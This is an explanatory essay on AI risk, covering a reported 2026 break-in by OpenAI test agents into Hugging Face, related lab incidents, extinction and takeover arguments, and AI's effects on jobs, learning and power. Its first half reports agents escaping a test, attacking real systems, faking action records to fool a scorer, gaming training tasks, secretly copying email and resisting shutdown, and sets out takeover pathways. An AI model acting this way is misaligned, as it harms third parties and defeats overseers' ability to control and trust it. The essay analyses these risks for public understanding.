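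By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared system, and the next day OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The company closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

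OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The test also lacked protections that OpenAI uses in its products, such as an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions before it takes them. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another later experiment, OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, and the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that an ordinary ChatGPT user was much less likely to get an agent that behaved this way.

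### How training can reward cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if the developers wanted something else. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an older experiment in which developers rewarded an AI system for collecting points in a computer race. The system learned to go in circles collecting points instead of racing to the finish.

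OpenAI found the same problem in the training of the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. One task was to recreate a program without seeing the original. An agent gained access to the original, copied it and got the reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and training rewarded that too. This behaviour became more frequent as training went on.

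Impossible tasks make this worse. Under DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero, which compares the scores of 16 attempts with their average, a model learns nothing if all 16 fail. But suppose one attempt cheats and passes:

- The average score is 1/16, or about 0.06.
- The cheating attempt is 0.94 above the average, and the other attempts are 0.06 below it.
- Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.24 gives the cheating attempt a score of 3.9.

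A right answer scored only 1.73 when four of the 16 attempts were right. So the rarer the success, the harder training pushes the model to repeat it, and the only way to pass an impossible task is to cheat. OpenAI's formula may differ, but any method that rewards a pass without detecting the cheating will also push the model toward cheating.

Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but this can train the model to hide its cheating. Suppose the model gains one point each time it cheats unnoticed and loses three each time it is caught. If developers catch 40 per cent of cheating, it earns an average of 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6 points, so training discourages it. If the model happens to cheat in a way that cuts detection to 10 per cent, cheating earns an average of 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points, so training encourages it.

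In lectures published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the preference training behind ChatGPT, argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also argues that developers can't yet count on any of the available remedies.

The July break-in happened during a test, and test scores don't normally change a model's parameters. The agents were therefore pursuing a score that brought them no reward, probably because earlier training had made such behaviour habitual. But score-seeking doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Many of these agents had already given up on succeeding, which makes their willingness to take that risk less surprising.

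### Security failure or unintended goal

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI ran powerful hacking agents in a poorly guarded environment and didn't respond properly to the alarms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, treats neglected security as the default interpretation in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

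Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. The UN panel's more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. OpenAI partly agrees, describing the actions in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

The agents had a goal in the fairly modest sense that they kept working towards a passing score for days and changed their approach when something failed. Seeking a passing score is very different from seeking power over people. Agents also researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The trials were small, and in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person.

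The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Better barriers would have kept the agents inside, but the agents would still have looked for a way out. If they hadn't tended to look for one, they would have stayed inside even with poor barriers. A company that fixes only its security therefore has to stop every escape attempt, even as models become better at finding flaws.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established how the tendency arose. OpenAI defined the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the training and the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*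 explains that METR wants outsiders to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and that this tracing could take weeks or months.

### Other cases in 2026

Hindustan Times lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all from tests in which models had internet access by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package, which real systems then installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 read someone's personal information, and an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

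Opus 4.7 carried out the attack its testers had asked for, but on the wrong company, a real business that lost its records. The attack is better evidence of a badly prepared test than of an unintended goal, though the harm to the business is much the same either way.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier, after a reset of its context, an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and no email left the system. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in documents.

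The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The previous peak was 10.5, in March. But the number of reports also depends on how many people use agents and how much attention the subject gets. More people were presumably looking for such incidents after the Hugging Face story, so the higher count doesn't show that agents are becoming less obedient.

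### What extinction would require

Going from these incidents to human extinction would take several more steps. AI systems would have to become far more capable, pursue lasting goals that conflict with human survival, and have the means to defeat humanity. People would also have to fail to notice or stop them.

Christiano made a detailed case for the danger in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He defines an "AI takeover" as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even an American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. But a takeover as he defines it could leave most people alive, so he is not arguing that extinction is certain.

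He thinks the Hugging Face break-in went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take full control. Those are very large exceptions. He calls the damage so far "very small-scale harms" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

### Greater capability

There is good evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable. Christiano cites a test in which the Center for AI Safety, a research group, gives AI systems freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems did less than 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40 per cent. He also thinks AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had.

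Everything beyond that is a forecast. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He expects AI to speed up its own development. Over two months, he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds, though he has low confidence in the data. He says three METR researchers reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic's private data for weeks, but they couldn't publish their results, so outsiders can't check them.

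Brookings objected in July 2025 that exponential growth can't go on forever, and cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The objection is sound in principle, but leaves open when growth will stop. Brookings also thought progress had already slowed, which looks wrong given how much METR's time horizons have grown since.

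### Lasting goals that conflict with people's

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly have goals its makers didn't intend. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says, "You don't get what you train for." Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for foods that helped their ancestors survive. Once people could make as much tasty food as they liked, the same taste began to make them ill.

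Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of an AI that behaves well in training and later has far more power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computers, so the AI would have a reason to take them and little reason to leave people what they need to live. People would die because they were in the way, even if the AI didn't hate them, much as animals die when a company builds on their land.

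The comparison with food shows that a trained preference can stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. OpenAI's agents are an example, since passing tests was supposed to reflect skill. But the comparison can't show which goals a future model would have, how strong they would be, or that all of them would rule out human survival.

Brookings rejected the idea that models have goals. It said that even superintelligent models would do only what people tell them to, but conceded that badly worded tasks could have terrible results. The July break-in is hard to reconcile with the claim that models do only what they are told. OpenAI had told its agents to solve test problems, and hundreds of them attacked another company while writing that this was outside their task.

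There is evidence that training can produce unintended goals that last for days. The extinction argument requires a model to have a conflicting goal that lasts for months, persists across separate tasks, and extends beyond the task it was given. Nobody has shown that a model has such a goal.

### Detecting and stopping the system

OpenAI took 11 days to notice agents that had reached the internet on 8 July. Within days of understanding what had happened, it shut down all work with the unreleased family of models. The shutdown was relatively easy because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers. Stopping a model would be much harder if copies were running on machines around the world.

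The UN panel warns that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. Its preliminary report in July found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and Rudaw reports that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Resistance in a test is evidence that the behaviour can occur, but an AI that resists an instruction to stop may not be able to prevent someone from cutting its power.

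*Експерт от OpenAI*, 24 Chasa's account of Christiano's first lecture, says an AI might escape human control by taking over one company, spreading through the internet to others and recruiting people to its side. Christiano also expects much of AI development to become too hard for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. If the checkers shared the unintended goals of the systems they checked, their approval would be weak evidence that those systems were safe.

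Slowing down might not be simple either. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano worries that if a company builds a powerful model and delays using it for safety reasons, someone could steal it. The poor security this relies on already exists at AI companies, but the rest of the sequence is a forecast.

### The means to defeat humanity

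Gary Marcus objects that nobody has given a convincing account of how a machine would kill every human, and his objection applies to this last step. People are spread across continents and remote islands, including places with little technology. A disease that killed 99 per cent of people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave about 80 million alive.

Christiano names hacking, political persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as the means an AI might use. Agents can already break into well-defended companies, and robots can carry out a few physical tasks under a model's control. But chatbots' effects on political opinions had mostly faded when researchers checked months later, and the mid-2025 models did not enable novices to make a virus. No existing system has shown anything close to a way of killing everyone. *AI 2027* and similar scenarios spell out the steps,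 but they rely on invented technology as well as invented events.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can know the details in advance, just as someone who plays chess against the best program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. They are right that the lack of a detailed plan doesn't prove we are safe. But people are sure about chess because they have seen such programs win many games under fixed rules. Nobody has seen a superintelligence act in the physical world, where even a brilliant plan may need factories, experiments and time.

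Marcus's objection is also much stronger against extinction than against an AI takeover. In a coup, a small group can gain power over millions of people by controlling the army, the money and communications, without killing most of the population. An AI that controlled those things might not need to kill everyone either. So a person can accept Marcus's point and still worry that humans could permanently lose control.

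### Estimates of the probability

The percentages in the news refer to different events and different periods:

| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if companies build AI as fast and easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
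| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |

The coin-flip figure is conditional, and Christiano expects the real probability to be much lower because companies won't develop AI as fast as possible. He still told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so the claim implies that a typical listener's lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident is more than about one in four.

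He says he has no model for calculating such figures, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", but this is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

Disagreements about each step can also produce a much larger disagreement about the result. If someone gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24 per cent (0.7⁴). Someone who gives each step 30 per cent gets 0.8 per cent. Neither can point to past cases that would settle the matter.

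Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, won't rule extinction out but calls it "a made-up risk" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He compares it to an alien landing and attributes the fear mainly to science fiction. The comparison has been weaker since July, because investigators have records of AI agents breaking out of a test and hiding what they did, and there are no comparable records of aliens. Those records make it harder to treat the first steps towards extinction as fiction, though they don't establish a 10 per cent risk.

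In the summary of its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel declines to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. That seems the most defensible position on the present evidence, although it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on the problem.

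### Marketing and distraction

Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has long promoted a myth of very clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warnings of extinction support this myth. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations also have a financial interest in such warnings, because urgency helps them raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

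In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi replies that companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, and that the most worried often feel they have to resign before they can speak. That is hard to explain if the warnings are an advertising campaign. But it doesn't fully answer Ball, who thinks the industry now believes its own myth, because people can sincerely hold a belief that flatters them.

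The objection that extinction risk distracts from other harms is about priorities. Brookings wanted policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, but said they would eventually have to face the distant danger too. The public, at least, doesn't seem to simply trade one concern for the other. In an American poll that Zvi quotes, 80 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would cause widespread job losses, and 64 per cent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so many must have believed both.

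Some precautions are useful whichever danger proves greater. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop the agents. Such limits protect customers both from ordinary mistakes and from an agent that breaks rules to score well.

In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for compulsory tests before release and a ban on models that fail them. Such a rule could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing and mostly involved a model OpenAI never intended to release.

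## Jobs, skills and concentrated power

A compulsory safety test would also let through a model that costs people their jobs by doing clerical work cheaply and well.

Suppose an insurer pays its staff $5 for each of 1,000 letters. Having a model draft a letter and a person quickly check it costs $1 per letter, but one draft in five is so bad that someone has to write the letter again for the full $5. The total cost still falls from $5,000 to $2,000, whether or not the model understands insurance or wants anything. The same applies when a model directs work instead of replacing it, for example by suggesting what a call-centre worker should say next.

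The sum doesn't show how many jobs would be lost. If cheaper letters led the insurer to send two and a half times as many, it would spend $5,000 again. Economists therefore have to measure employment rather than infer it from what a model can do.

### The employment gap among young workers

The best-known estimate comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, then followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

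Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

The 19 per cent figure mostly reflects employers hiring fewer young workers, and doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Young people in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or be dismissed. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across the whole sample.

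Some details point towards AI. The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025, long after the pandemic. It is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and doesn't appear where they mainly use Claude to help with their own work.

Other details don't fit that explanation as well. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 points once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may be struggling for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting them because it is best at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data sources also differ. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in a national survey.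 Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't show how much of the difference AI caused.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think researchers have blamed AI too soon. The jobs a language model can help with are largely the ones people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may be measuring the effect of remote work. New employees are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are elsewhere, which makes them a worse investment for an employer.

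Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior staff in occupations with high exposure, compared with those with low exposure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

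The timing also supports them. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

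Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from their own data. Adjusting for remote work only reduces the fall they found from 18 points to 15, and they find the same pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the results differ because they used payroll data, while Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and advertisements.

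The two causes may also work together. Deming argues that remote work split office jobs into separate written tasks, which are easier to hand to software. Lambert and Schindler limit their conclusion to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, so AI could matter more now even if they are right about those years.

### Graduates and other countries

Unemployment among new American graduates has not jumped, as it should have if AI were shutting young people out of work altogether. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the American government's monthly survey to compare summers only, because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. The rate was 7.3 per cent in the summer of 2026, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent for the previous four summers,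 according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This result is compatible with the payroll study. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. She may still be worse off, so a steady unemployment rate is only partly reassuring. Fairlie and Wu add that later graduates could be hit harder if companies keep increasing their use of AI.

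*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, a 2025 study, reports a more worrying result, a rise of 0.55 percentage points in the unemployment rate of graduates in more exposed occupations. But the American survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so this figure covers graduates who had lost or left such a job and omits those who never found a first job.

Results from other countries are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the German institute ifo found a 14 per cent fall in full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in jobs highly exposed to AI, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across the Union. Palladino's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations,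 although companies that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

Canada's figures are the opposite of what we would expect if AI were driving the decline in youth hiring. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could replace people.

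The clearest cases of replacement come from freelance work, where a customer can switch to a chatbot immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform on which writing jobs fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has cut some openings for beginners, but they don't support the claim that it has already caused mass unemployment.

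### From faster work to finished work

A model can make one task much faster without making the whole job much faster. If a programmer spends 30 per cent of her week writing code and a model lets her write it twice as fast, she saves 15 per cent of her week. Even if writing the code took no time, she would save only 30 per cent, because she would still have to find out what the customer wants, check the code and fix what breaks.

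In call centres, the task is close to the finished product, because customers call to get a problem solved. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study, also led by Brynjolfsson, in which an AI assistant helped staff solve about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Beginners benefited far more than experienced staff.

Economy-wide gains have been harder to find. According to IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究*, a Chinese report on several labour studies, research on 25,000 Danish workers found that users saved an average of 2.8 per cent of their working time, or about an hour a week, with no measurable change in pay or hours. The data cover only about the first two years after ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about agents.

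People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR study in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but this gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that rely on people's own estimates.

The number of hours AI agents run doesn't measure how much useful work they do. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's agents were running for six times as many hours as its employees worked. An hour of an agent's time may produce a useful program or an attempt that someone throws away, so the company doesn't necessarily finish seven times as much work as its employees would alone.

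### Learning with a chatbot

Students who use a chatbot can also finish more work but learn less from it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes, and then took an exam without any help.

| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
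|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The ordinary chatbot gave pupils the answer if they asked for it, and many did. They learned less than pupils who used books, but didn't realise it. The tutor version gave hints, and teachers had supplied it with the solutions and common mistakes. Pupils who used it did more than twice as well during practice as those with books, but learned only about as much.

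A newer experiment found a similar effect in adults. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported on 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But they chose for themselves how to use it, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

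Chatbots can also teach well. In a 2025 trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, students learned more in less time with a carefully prepared AI tutor than in a good class with a human teacher. The call-centre study is also encouraging, because when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, workers who had used it still did better than they had before they started using it.

These experiments lasted from about an hour to a few months and measured how people acquire a skill. Whether experts lose skills they already have is less clear. Doctors in Poland found growths in 28 per cent of bowel examinations before they had an AI system to help spot them. After they had got used to the system, they found growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The system analysed images and wasn't a language model, and other changes at the clinics could have contributed to the drop.

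A larger loss of skill could come from companies hiring fewer young people. Clemens Fuest, the president of ifo, warns in ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) that if companies stop hiring them, Europe could end up with unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers at the same time. Each company saves money by leaving training to others, and the shortage appears only years later, when senior staff retire. It would matter only if employers still needed experienced people by then. IT之家 reports that juniors' share of new technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since early 2025, though Anthropic says it is an unusual company.

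### Power over information, work and policy

Like Marcus, Philip Ball worries about AI companies' growing power. He argues in Prospect that the industry has set the terms of public debate, partly because politicians and journalists have few ways to question technical claims. Bender says in the same article that society needs "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power.

Control over information starts with everyday questions, such as a shop's opening hours, which Bender uses as an example in El Español. An AI summary gives a closing time, while the shop's own page shows who is making the claim and whether it applies on Sundays. She thinks people lose this context when they get answers instead of sources, and that this loss matters far more in politics.

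The company behind a chatbot can also change its answers for everyone at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The odd replies made that change easy to notice, but a slight preference for one party or product would be much harder to spot. Nobody has shown that a major chatbot company has secretly introduced such a preference to influence an election.

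Political donations are a more visible influence on policy. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a new American political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The companies evidently don't act as a bloc, but few of the people their products affect could pay for either campaign.

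The market for selling language models to businesses is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. A common index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, is therefore at least 2,770 (40² + 27² + 21²). American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when this index exceeds 1,800. But Anthropic was well behind OpenAI two years earlier, so these positions are not secure.

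Models with downloadable parameters are the strongest evidence against lasting control by a few companies. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by only about three months on average. A business that dislikes one supplier's prices or political views can run a downloadable model itself.

Using an open model still takes money. Even at half a byte per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro fill 800 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Many customers therefore rent such models from large data-centre companies. Menlo also estimated that open models' share of business use had fallen from 19 to 11 per cent in a year. Open models limit what the leading companies can charge or demand, but most people will go on using the chatbot that comes with their phone or their employer's software.

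### What employers and governments decide

Large language models make text easier to draft, and one model can answer millions of people, but the technology doesn't determine whether an insurer dismisses its clerks, gives them other work or sends more letters. According to Infobae, the University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum has observed that the companies spending the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most. The subscriptions may not have created those jobs, since growing companies tend to buy more of everything, but heavy use of AI doesn't force a company to shrink.

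Competition limits these choices. An insurer that keeps paying $5 a letter may lose customers to one that pays $2, and a company that trains beginners may then lose them to a rival that doesn't train its own. Governments can change the incentives by sharing the cost of training, and ifo wants them to track hiring by age and occupation using data on how companies actually use AI. Bender warns against writing rules for a "thinking machine", and such rules would leave out a manager's decision not to hire.
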